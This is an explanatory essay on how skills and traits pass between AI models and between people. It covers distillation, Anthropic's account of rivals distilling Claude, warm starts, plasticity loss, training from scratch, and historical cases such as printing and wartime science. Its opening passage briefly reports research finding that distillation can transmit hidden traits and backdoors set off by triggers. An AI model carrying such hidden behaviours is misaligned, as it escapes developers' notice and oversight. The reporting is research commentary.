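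*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model could gain a trait related to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's trait itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have used distillation to pass on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

Distillation between models with a common base can therefore work partly like copying, since it passes on changes that nobody noticed or chose to include. Distillation between unrelated models, like teaching between people, passes on only what the outputs show. A company that trains a model on filtered text from its own earlier model has more reason to worry about hidden faults than one that trains on a competitor's text.

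### Distillation between companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of secretly training on the answers of its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

By Anthropic's account, the companies mainly wanted skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. Some of DeepSeek's requests gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. This partly avoids the weakness the 2023 paper found, because the student trains on the steps as well as the result. Other requests had Claude grade answers so its scores could guide another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax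 moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence, and the post includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it sells access to Claude and used the episode to argue for American restrictions on chip exports. It calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method but objects to rivals breaking its terms of service. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

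The post doesn't show how much the companies' models improved. If an average exchange was 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the three campaigns collected about 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the number used to pretrain Llama 3 70B. Distillation on that scale can only add to a model that is already pretrained, and what it adds may be narrow. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and a student trained on answers to coding questions would see few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request.

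### Why open models are only months behind

If distillation lets weaker developers catch up, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones should be small. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at four months. For each day since 1 January, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better on an index of many benchmarks. They counted a closed model as clearly better if it scored higher in more than 95 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. The lag rose to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

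Epoch acknowledges that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed lags of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. According to the newsletter Interconnects, such comparisons run the models in simple standard software, not in the coding tools that developers train them to use.

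Patel takes the short lag as evidence that progress comes mainly from data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that data can leak through a company's public service, because anyone can ask the model questions and train on the replies. Training tricks and details of network design can't leak that way. If they were the main source of progress, he reasons, laggards would find it harder to catch up than they do.

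But training methods also spread in other ways. Google researchers published the Chinchilla results and DiLoCo, which any competitor could use, and employees take what they know to new jobs. A follower can also skip the leader's failed experiments and benefit just from knowing that a result is possible. It may hire the same kinds of experts to write training examples, which would support Patel's claim that data matters most even if no distillation took place.

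Epoch's data fit all of these explanations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Learning from a stronger model's answers could explain a difference that large, but so could five months of better methods.

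The longer lags on private and unusual tests are somewhat more informative. A student learns best what its developer asked the teacher about, so distillation should leave gaps elsewhere. But tuning a model to do well on public benchmarks would leave the same gaps. Finding out which caused them would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the other company's answers and one without, and the companies able to do this have little reason to publish the results.

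## Why new frontier models are mostly trained from scratch

A company that wants to improve on its last model can copy that model's weights exactly and continue training from there. Companies do this for many of their releases, but for the biggest steps they usually start a new network from random weights and pretrain it on trillions of tokens, many of which were already used to train the old model.

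### Which models are new

OpenAI's releases illustrate the pattern. The company did not fully retrain a base model between GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and GPT-5.5, in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. In between, it released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4, which presumably all built on older base models. The Next Web doesn't attribute the claim to OpenAI, but *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks the company's models, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train".

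GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, also appears to have been trained from scratch. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called its training run the company's largest. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, adds that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas. Google states in its documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, that the model is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one.

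Some major releases do continue from old weights. DeepSeek made V3.1 in 2025 by adding 840 billion tokens of training to the V3 base model's original 14.8 trillion. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by pretraining the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, roughly doubling its total.

Developers usually pretrain a base model, release several models from it over a year or so, and start again. They reuse the base because fine-tuning it five times costs far less than pretraining five bases, but this doesn't explain why they eventually pretrain a new one.

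### Old weights in a new network

Weights only work in the network they come from, and developers usually change the network between one base model and the next. For example, a language model starts by looking up each token in a table with one row of weights per token. If the developer adopts a new token list, the row that used to represent "cat" may now represent something else. If the developer doubles the width of a layer from 4,096 units to 8,192, a matrix of about 17 million weights becomes one of 67 million, and the old weights can fill only a quarter of it. If the developer switches to a new kind of layer, the old weights may be unusable.

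Keeping the old design would avoid these problems, but a year of research has usually turned up a better one.

Old weights also carry the effects of old data. If a developer discovers that the last model was trained on millions of false or duplicated pages, it can filter them out of the next model's training text, but it can't subtract them from the old weights, because each page slightly changed a great many weights. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers want) through changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A developer can change the grading for an existing model, but a change to the pretraining data has its full effect only on a model that was never trained on the old mix.

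Training from scratch may also remove some faults that nobody has noticed. In the experiments with lists of numbers, a hidden preference passed between models with the same starting weights but not between unrelated ones. A model that continues from its predecessor's weights directly inherits all the predecessor's hidden traits.

### Warm starts

Even when the design stays the same, continuing to train old weights can produce a worse model than starting again. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, until it stopped improving. They then continued training it on the whole collection (a warm start) and compared it with a network trained on the whole collection from the beginning.

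Both networks fitted their training pictures equally well. On new pictures, the warm-started network got 51.7 per cent right and the fresh one 56.2 per cent. With the Adam training rule, the scores were 74.4 and 78.0. The gap with Adam widened to 6.4 points on a harder collection with a hundred categories, but was almost zero on photographs of house numbers. When pictures arrived a thousand at a time, a network that continued training after each delivery fell further and further behind networks that started again each time.

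Ash and Adams tried many combinations of settings to close the gap. Some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took just as long to train. Their final weights also bore little relation to their starting weights, so the first round of training had in effect been lost.

One cause may be that the network pays too much attention to the new data. A network that has already fitted a picture makes almost no error on it, so that picture contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while new pictures produce large gradients. Ash and Adams found a simple remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round, they set every weight to:

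new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing its answers much. In a simple three-layer network, a λ of 0.6 multiplies the scores for each answer by 0.6³, or about 0.22. If two answers had scores 4 apart, the better one still ranks first, but its probability drops from 0.98 to about 0.70. This lower confidence noticeably increases the network's error on old pictures, so old and new data both influence the next training steps. With this trick, warm-started networks matched fresh ones and trained faster.

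This is weak evidence about frontier models. The networks were small and had trained on the first half of the pictures many times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Ash and Adams also found that warm starts often help when the second collection is small, as in fine-tuning. Kimi K2.5 shows that a warm start on trillions of tokens can produce a strong model, but only an equally large run from random weights could show whether a fresh start would have produced a stronger one.

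### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, which damages old skills.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, the simplest kind, or worse. In a second test, a network learned a hundred categories of picture, five at a time, with the old ones still in its training data. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs.

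Many units in these networks had stopped responding to any input. The team kept the networks learning with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, but they note that the usual way to add a lot of new data to any large network is to discard it and train a new one on the old and new data together.

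Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a similar test on text. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. Training on more languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually they began to learn it more slowly. This slowdown began after one round in the smallest models and after seven in one with 83 million weights.

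From these results the team fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, excluding the token table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model with 1 billion weights should begin to decline after about 360 blocks (1.8 trillion tokens), and one with 7 billion weights after about 9 trillion tokens. These forecasts are consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion.

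Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making models bigger only delays the problem, because doubling the number of weights gives about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline. That is true, but the delay could be very long. Patel estimates that a frontier model has 5 trillion weights, for which the formula gives about 2,000 trillion tokens, or twenty pretraining runs of 100 trillion. This extrapolation is extremely risky, because such a model is 16,000 times larger than any in the experiment and has a different design. Still, the formula suggests that the models at risk are small ones that developers train on thousands of tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. It gives little reason to think that companies retrain their largest models because of loss of plasticity.

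No one yet knows what causes the decline. In one model more than 95 per cent of the units in a single layer had become inactive, but the model with the largest decline showed no steady increase in inactive units. The decline also appeared in models that read all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining, so abrupt changes of language can't fully explain it.

### How much the old weights could save

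Suppose the last pretraining run used one unit of computing and the next will use five. If the old weights were a perfect head start, they would save one unit out of five, or 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, the same as the interval between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute totals, so outsiders can't tell how much larger the GPT-5.5 run was.

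The developer would probably spend the saving on more training. A budget of five units plus a perfect head start is equivalent to six units, or 20 per cent more compute. Under the Chinchilla law, with the best split between weights and data, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to:

1/C^(αβ/(α+β)) = 1/C^0.154

C is the compute, and α and β are the published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28. Raising C by 20 per cent lowers this removable loss by about 2.8 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other growth factors. The calculation assumes that compute spent on the old model was as useful as the same amount spent on the new one.

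| New run's compute, relative to the old run | Largest possible saving | Reduction in removable loss if the developer spends the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 1.5% |
| 5 times | 20% | 2.8% |
| 2 times | 50% | 6.0% |
| 1.2 times | 83% | 8.9% |

At fivefold growth, a developer who keeps the old weights gains at most 2.8 per cent and gives up the chance to change the design, the token list and the early training data. If the warm start makes the removable loss 3 per cent worse, there is no gain. I suspect this calculation explains more of the industry's behaviour than the evidence on warm starts and plasticity, because the gain is small even if old weights work perfectly.

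The case for training from scratch weakens when compute grows slowly. If a run is only 1.2 times as large as the last, starting again repeats five sixths of the work. Moonshot was close to the twofold row with Kimi K2.5, since the new training was about as long as the old. Reusing the old weights could have saved it up to half the cost of a fresh run covering both. Small companies and universities with flat budgets have an even stronger reason to continue from an existing open-weight model. If growth in training spending slows, the largest developers may also choose to build on existing weights.

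### Growing, converting and operating on old models

Developers who want to reuse weights in a different network have several methods to choose from.

In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced Net2Net, which enlarges a network without changing what it computes. To widen a layer, it duplicates a unit and divides the outgoing weights between the two copies. If the original unit fed the next layer through a weight of 0.8, each copy does so through a weight of 0.4, so the next layer receives the same total. To add a layer, Net2Net inserts one that passes its input on unchanged. Training then continues, and the new parts gradually learn functions of their own.

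Later researchers applied the idea to language models. bert2BERT, a 2021 method, saved about 45 per cent of the computing needed to pretrain a small model by starting from one about half the size. That is near the 50 per cent ceiling in the table for a doubling of compute. In 2023 a Chinese team built a model with 101 billion weights by starting with 16 billion and adding the rest in stages.

Another method turns an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture of experts, in which some layers hold several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small router sends each token to only one or a few of them, so the model can have many more weights without much more computing per token. Google researchers showed in 2022 that a developer can copy a dense model's block into every expert, add an untrained router and continue training. The experts start out identical and specialise during this further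 training.

The head start from reusing a trained model doesn't last long. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI converted a small dense model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of experts. Another mixture of experts that they trained from random weights caught up with the converted model after about 500 billion tokens and then passed it.

The best-documented case of reuse is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes training one network of about 159 million weights over ten months, during which the game's rules and the network's design both changed repeatedly. After each change, the team fitted the old weights into the new network instead of starting again, a method they call surgery.

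Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by weights of 0.5 each, and a new version of the game gives players something new to keep track of. The engineers add a third input with a weight of zero. The network plays exactly as before, and further training can raise the new weight if the information is useful. For some changes, the team could only find weights that approximately preserved the network's skill.

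They performed more than twenty successful surgeries and many that failed. One of the successful surgeries let them move to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions, when they had no time to train a new network.

Afterwards the team trained a second network, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game and the final design. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth of the roughly 770 that OpenAI Five had used. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it. They say the training took two months, but the start and end dates they give are less than four weeks apart.

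Surgery saved time while the game and the design were still changing. Restarting after each of twenty changes, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although the team says it would have made fewer changes if it had needed to restart each time. But Berner and colleagues also report that the network they had modified through surgery levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained from scratch. Fresh weights don't explain the whole difference, because Rerun also played the final version of the game from the start, with settings that had taken the team ten months to find. The two runs suggest keeping the weights while the training setup is changing and starting again once it has settled. Companies that make several releases from one base model and then pretrain another are doing something similar.

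None of these methods has become the default for frontier models. Each one limits the new model to designs that fit the old weights, and the saving shrinks as compute grows. Developers also plan their largest runs by extrapolating from many small ones, which normally start from random weights. A company about to commit 100,000 chips for months has good reason to start its large run the same way, so that it can forecast the result.

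Some researchers expect this to change. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, predicted that people would copy a capable agent and let it go on learning, instead of "spending zillions of dollars" to retrain from the internet. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and described a cure that combines continual backpropagation with a separate learning rate for every weight, so that one new example changes only a few weights. But his business partner Khurram Javed said that they couldn't add these methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn as it acquires its knowledge. Their first step would therefore be to train a new model from scratch. Their company, Oak Lab, is pursuing this approach but has not yet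 shown that it works at the scale of a frontier model.

### What a new model inherits

Rerun inherited nearly everything from OpenAI Five, including the training software, the scoring of good and bad play, and the settings, but not its weights. A new language model inherits similar things from its developer's previous model.

A developer training a new model from scratch still reuses data, including filtered web text, books, and the sample answers and scoring guides that experts wrote for earlier models. It also reuses the code that divides the work among thousands of chips and recovers when some fail. It keeps its training recipes, such as how quickly to change the weights, how large a batch to use and which mixture of text works best, many of them learned from failed experiments. The checkers for reinforcement learning carry over too, since a program that tests whether code works can score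 any model that writes code.

These things stay useful longer than weights because they don't depend on the network's design. A developer who changes the token list can divide the same text into the new tokens.

The old model can also help make the new one by writing text for it to train on, which is distillation, and by grading its answers. Clark said that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major role in supervising training, according to Franzen. "Supervising" could mean anything from grading answers to watching the training run for faults.

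Human institutions pass on much the same things, such as books, equipment, methods and examinations, and their new members also start almost from nothing. Unlike a university, a developer chooses this, since it could copy the old weights instead. The developer also keeps the old model, so it loses money but no skill if the new one turns out badly.

A fresh start may suit people for some of the same reasons. Ash and Adams mention earlier research in which a network trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones never did as well as one trained only on sharp ones. The earlier researchers compared this with critical periods in human vision. Adults can relearn a surprising amount, though. Javed gave the example of people who can't walk because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet.

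### Can experience pass to the next generation?

Released models learn almost nothing lasting from their work, but perhaps this matters less if their successors can learn from it. Suppose a million copies of a model spend a week on real jobs and write down what they found out, and the developer adds their notes to the pretraining text for the next model. Each generation would know more than the last, even though no single model would learn after release. Human knowledge grows in a similar way, since people die without passing on most of what they know, and the next generation starts from what they taught and wrote.

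If a developer trains a new model indiscriminately on an old model's output, the new model can at best equal the old one, however much of that text it trains on. As in distillation, its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the old model's.

In practice, a model trained on an older model's text may do worse, because developers often make a model choose likely tokens more often than its probabilities indicate. If the old model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.5 it picks them with probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. If the next model learns these as its own probabilities and writes text at the same setting, the third token's chance, originally one in ten, falls to about one in 2,400. Mistakes can become entrenched in the same way, because a model trained on a confident error repeats it in the text used to train its successor.

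New knowledge has to come from something outside the model that separates good output from bad. If the old model solves a kind of problem once in ten attempts, a program can keep only the correct solutions, and the next model, trained on those, may solve it far more often. Test results, experiments and customers' reactions can also show which output is good. With the customer's permission, a developer could also train on project files like those in which Monperrus found his agents' discoveries.

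In the podcast, Sutton called training on synthetic data, meaning data that models or simulators generate, "a big mistake" because a simulated world is always much smaller than the real one. Javed argued that human experts have to decide which synthetic data is good, so their time limits how much developers can make. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do. Someone would have to understand this kind of flight before they could generate good examples of it. This objection is fair where results are hard to check. It applies less to programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and hardly at all to records of real work, which are not synthetic in Sutton's sense.

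Another difficulty is that the notes would be a tiny share of the training text. If each of the million copies wrote 10,000 tokens of useful notes in its week, the total would be 10 billion tokens, or 0.01 per cent of a pretraining run of 100 trillion. A model would probably learn little from a lesson that appears only once in so much text. Shenfeld and colleagues needed about five times as much text as the original articles to teach a model a set of recent facts. The developer could repeat the notes or have a model expand them into explanations and exercises, much as teachers turn research into textbooks. It could also save them for fine-tuning, where they would make up a larger share of the text and could be used without waiting a year for the next base model.

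The notes would also leave out any skill that the old model could use but not describe. Developers can partly avoid this by training the new model on finished work as well as advice, since a good program shows some of the skill that went into it. People learn from finished work too, but the novices at St Andrews learned much less from finished flakes than from a tutor's instruction. A new model can train on millions of examples, and its developer can use the old model to produce more, whereas an archaeologist can't get more flakes from an ancient toolmaker.

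## What cheaper transmission did to human progress

People have never been able to copy a skill the way a developer copies a file, but passing on knowledge has several times become much easier or harder. Printers made books much cheaper, for example, and wars have cut scientists off from one another's work or suddenly given them access to it. Economists have used these episodes to estimate how much progress depends on how easily people can share what they know.

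Making skills easier to share clearly helps known techniques spread, but it is harder to tell whether it also helps people create new ones. Suppose a town has ten carpenters, of whom the slowest makes one chair a week, the next two, and so on up to ten. If they all learn the best carpenter's method, the average rises from 5.5 chairs a week to 10. After that, it rises only if somebody invents a faster method. Figures for economic growth combine the gains from spreading old techniques with the gains from inventing new ones.

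### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Historians often call this a revolution, but economists who looked for its effect in national figures, such as output per person, found none. The economic historian Gregory Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small", because people spent so little of their income on books.

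Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared the growth of cities with and without printing presses. Hardly any records of city incomes survive, so he used population to measure prosperity. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, usually because its trade was doing well. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that already had a press grew about 20 percentage points more than cities that did not. In the century before, they had grown no faster than similar cities.

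Printers may still have chosen cities that were about to do well. To deal with this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type, and printers spread from there, so distance affected a city's chance of getting a press early for reasons that had little to do with its prospects.

With each doubling of distance from Mainz, a city was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 and grew about 2 per cent less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through printing, a 4-point higher chance of a press raised growth by 2 per cent, so having a press raised it by about 25 times as much, or 50 per cent. Dittmar's unrounded figures, converted from logarithms, give 78 per cent.

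The method depends on that assumption, so Dittmar tested it. He repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of them gave a significant result. He also found no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth before printing spread. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated link was somewhat stronger in the earlier century than after printing spread, but too imprecise to rule out chance. The figure of 78 per cent is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to a tripling. The 20-point difference is a safer guide to the size of the effect, though it cannot by itself show that printing was the cause.

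Most of the gain went to ports. Cities without a port that adopted printing early had only a small advantage, which could have been chance. Dittmar attributes the ports' larger gain to printers selling merchants the knowledge they needed. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was written for young men going into trade, and Luca Pacioli published the first description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Hundreds of such manuals followed.

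Merchants had already worked out these methods, so the manuals mainly spread known techniques. After adjusting for size, location and institutions, Dittmar estimates that printing cities had gained about 21 per cent on other cities by 1600, 30 per cent by 1700 and 35 per cent by 1800. More than half of the gain came in the first century, as one would expect if the cities were catching up with existing best practice. Without adjusting for those factors, the lead in 1800 was only 7 points, partly because printers had favoured large cities, which tended to grow slowly.

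City growth is also weak evidence of growth in whole economies. If a press drew merchants from a town that had none, one place gained what another lost. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century. This assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere, for which he gives some evidence. If the assumption is partly wrong, that would explain how printing could have large effects on cities but no visible effect on countries.

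Print also did less to spread craft skill than bookkeeping, and printing itself is an example. Type needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had trained under Gutenberg, his partners or one of their former apprentices. The first known printed instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, about ninety years after the invention. Printers could copy a page hundreds of times, but anyone who wanted to become a printer still had to find one to learn from, much as laboratories that wanted a TEA laser had to learn from people who had built one.

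The effects of cheap print also depended on how people used it. Protestant reformers used it to spread their ideas, and Dittmar thinks the religious wars that followed may have cancelled some of printing's economic benefits. During the Thirty Years War, the output of German presses fell by about 80 per cent. According to a later project's results on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, the effect of printing also depended heavily on how much printers competed.

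### Learning from people outside the family

Until the nineteenth century, most people learned a trade by working beside someone who practised it, so how easily skills spread depended largely on who was willing to teach whom. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) argues that Europe pulled ahead of China, India and the Middle East before the Industrial Revolution partly because its apprentices could learn from strangers.

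The argument starts from the problem that a master who has accepted a fee and a boy's labour may be tempted to teach him badly, because teaching takes effort. A contract can't list everything the boy should learn, and his parents can't easily check what he is taught. A father has no such conflict with his own son, but outside the household somebody has to make masters keep their promises. In the model, that may be a clan (an extended family whose members rely on reputation), a guild (an association of all the masters in a trade) or a state that enforces contracts through its courts.

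In the model, an apprentice who sees several techniques adopts the best one. In the town of ten carpenters, an apprentice who learns from one master chosen at random makes 5.5 chairs a week on average. One who learns from two masters makes 7.15 on average, and one who learns from four makes about 8.5. But two uncles who learned from the same grandfather probably make chairs the same way, so learning from the second adds almost nothing. Clans therefore spread good ideas among their members but not much further.

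Guilds let apprentices learn from masters they weren't related to. Some also had newly trained craftsmen, called journeymen, work for several masters in different towns. Guilds could restrict the number of apprentices to keep prices high, and historians still argue about whether they did more harm than good. In the model, the benefit of learning from a wider range of people outweighs the harm from restricting apprentices.

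The model also gives a reason why clan societies did not switch. New institutions take a lot of resources to set up, and clans already worked fairly well, so people in them had less to gain from switching than Europeans, who had mostly relied on small families.

The historical evidence supports some of the steps. Masters and apprentices were far less likely to be related in Europe than elsewhere. European shipbuilders, clockmakers, lens grinders and others made great advances after 1500, and few of their advances before 1700 owed much to written science. But Europe differed from China and India in many other ways, and de la Croix and colleagues say they are examining only one cause among many. Comparing a few large regions can't show how much of the gap was due to apprenticeship.

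In the model, craftsmen come up with some new ideas, but most progress comes from young workers adopting the best of what their elders do. The model also leaves out the copying losses in Henrich's formula. With perfect copying and no new ideas, every carpenter would eventually make ten chairs a week, and progress would stop.

### Scientists who lost access

Science is a better test of whether easier transmission also helps people create new knowledge, because scientists publish what they discover. The First World War cut many of them off from one another at a known date. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies.

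Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the other side in the war fell by about 85 per cent, relative to work from scientists' home countries. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in this way, as they should have if scientists were refusing to cite the enemy for political reasons. It is more likely that they hadn't seen the new research.

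To measure the damage, the team compared fields within the same country. Before the war, American biochemists relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists relied more on leading research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. The result held when the team left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and allowed for differences in how the war affected each side and field.

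Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the other half, partly because people who publish more have more to lose.

To look for signs of new ideas, the team also searched paper titles for words that no earlier title had used, such as "isotope" and "magnetron". They then searched for the same words in 2.5 million American patents, where "magnetron" appeared 9,638 times. Scientists who had lost access to foreign research introduced fewer new words and fewer words that later appeared in patents, and they produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination. This is some of the best evidence that access to existing knowledge affects discovery as well as the spread of known techniques.

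This is still evidence about the effect of suddenly losing other people's results, which these scientists had built their research around. Giving the same scientists twice as much to read might not have raised their output by anywhere near 30 per cent.

### Scientists who gained access

In 1942, during the Second World War, the American government began letting publishers reprint German science books without the German copyright owners' permission. Prices fell by 25 per cent on average, and some fell much further. NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* gives the example of a standard handbook of organic chemistry that went from $2,000 to $400.

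Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied 334 of these books in chemistry and mathematics. They compared citations by authors writing in English, who benefited most from the cheap editions, with citations by other authors. They then made the same comparison for Swiss books, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. By this measure, English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67 per cent. The absolute gain was small, about 0.2 citations per book per year according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021). That implies a typical book had been receiving about 0.3.

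Libraries were probably the main channel. By 1956 both rich and poor American libraries held the reprinted books, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Universities within 25 miles of a reprinted book later produced 2.2 times more mathematics PhDs a year than universities further away. Patents that used knowledge from the books rose by 15 per cent. The PhD and patent results matter because a rise in citations alone might only mean that authors were citing a cheap book in place of an expensive one.

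Cheap books helped mathematicians much more than chemists, because a mathematician can start work with just a new book, while a chemist may also need a laboratory.

Some chemists and biologists who want to build on an experiment need the original materials, such as bacteria or a line of human cells, as much as the paper that describes them. Researchers often share these informally, but they have little reason to help a rival or to check that a sample is labeled correctly. In the 1970s, biologists learned that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Checking a cell line against the original is harder than checking a copied computer file.

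Biological resource centres are public collections that test such materials, store them and send them to anyone qualified who asks. To measure what the centres add, Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, tracked citations to the article that first described each sample. Good samples may be more likely to end up in a major collection, which would make the collection look more useful than it is. So the researchers concentrated on samples that a major centre received years after publication, when it took over smaller collections for reasons unrelated to how much the samples were used. After the transfer, citations to the articles rose by 57 to 135 per cent.

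The centres also keep samples that nobody wants yet. In the late 1960s, researchers found a heat-resistant bacterium in Yellowstone's hot springs and deposited it in one of the centres. More than fifteen years later, Kary Mullis used it in developing the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize. In MIT News' *Research goes viral*, Stern says that producing knowledge doesn't by itself make it usable by others.

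More access doesn't always help, however. Biasi and Moser mention an experiment in which researchers made randomly chosen journal articles free to read. Scientists downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more within a year. Biasi and Moser think a year may be too short, which is reasonable, since loans of the reprinted German books peaked around 1955, thirteen years after the programme began. Another possible explanation is that most of the scientists who would have cited the articles already had access to them.

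### The growing burden of knowledge

By most measures, progress per scientist slowed over the last century, even though photocopiers, cheap flights and the internet made knowledge easier to access. If access to knowledge speeds up discovery, progress per scientist should have accelerated.

One explanation is that each discovery leaves the next generation with more to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that innovators respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly. Narrow specialists can do less alone, so they have to work in teams, and each person contributes less to progress. In the 2005 version, Jones derived six predictions from this idea and found evidence for each in data on individual inventors. The idea could also explain why doctorates take longer than they used to.

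*The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a study by Jones of Nobel laureates and great inventors. Their average age when they did their best-known work rose by about six years during the twentieth century.

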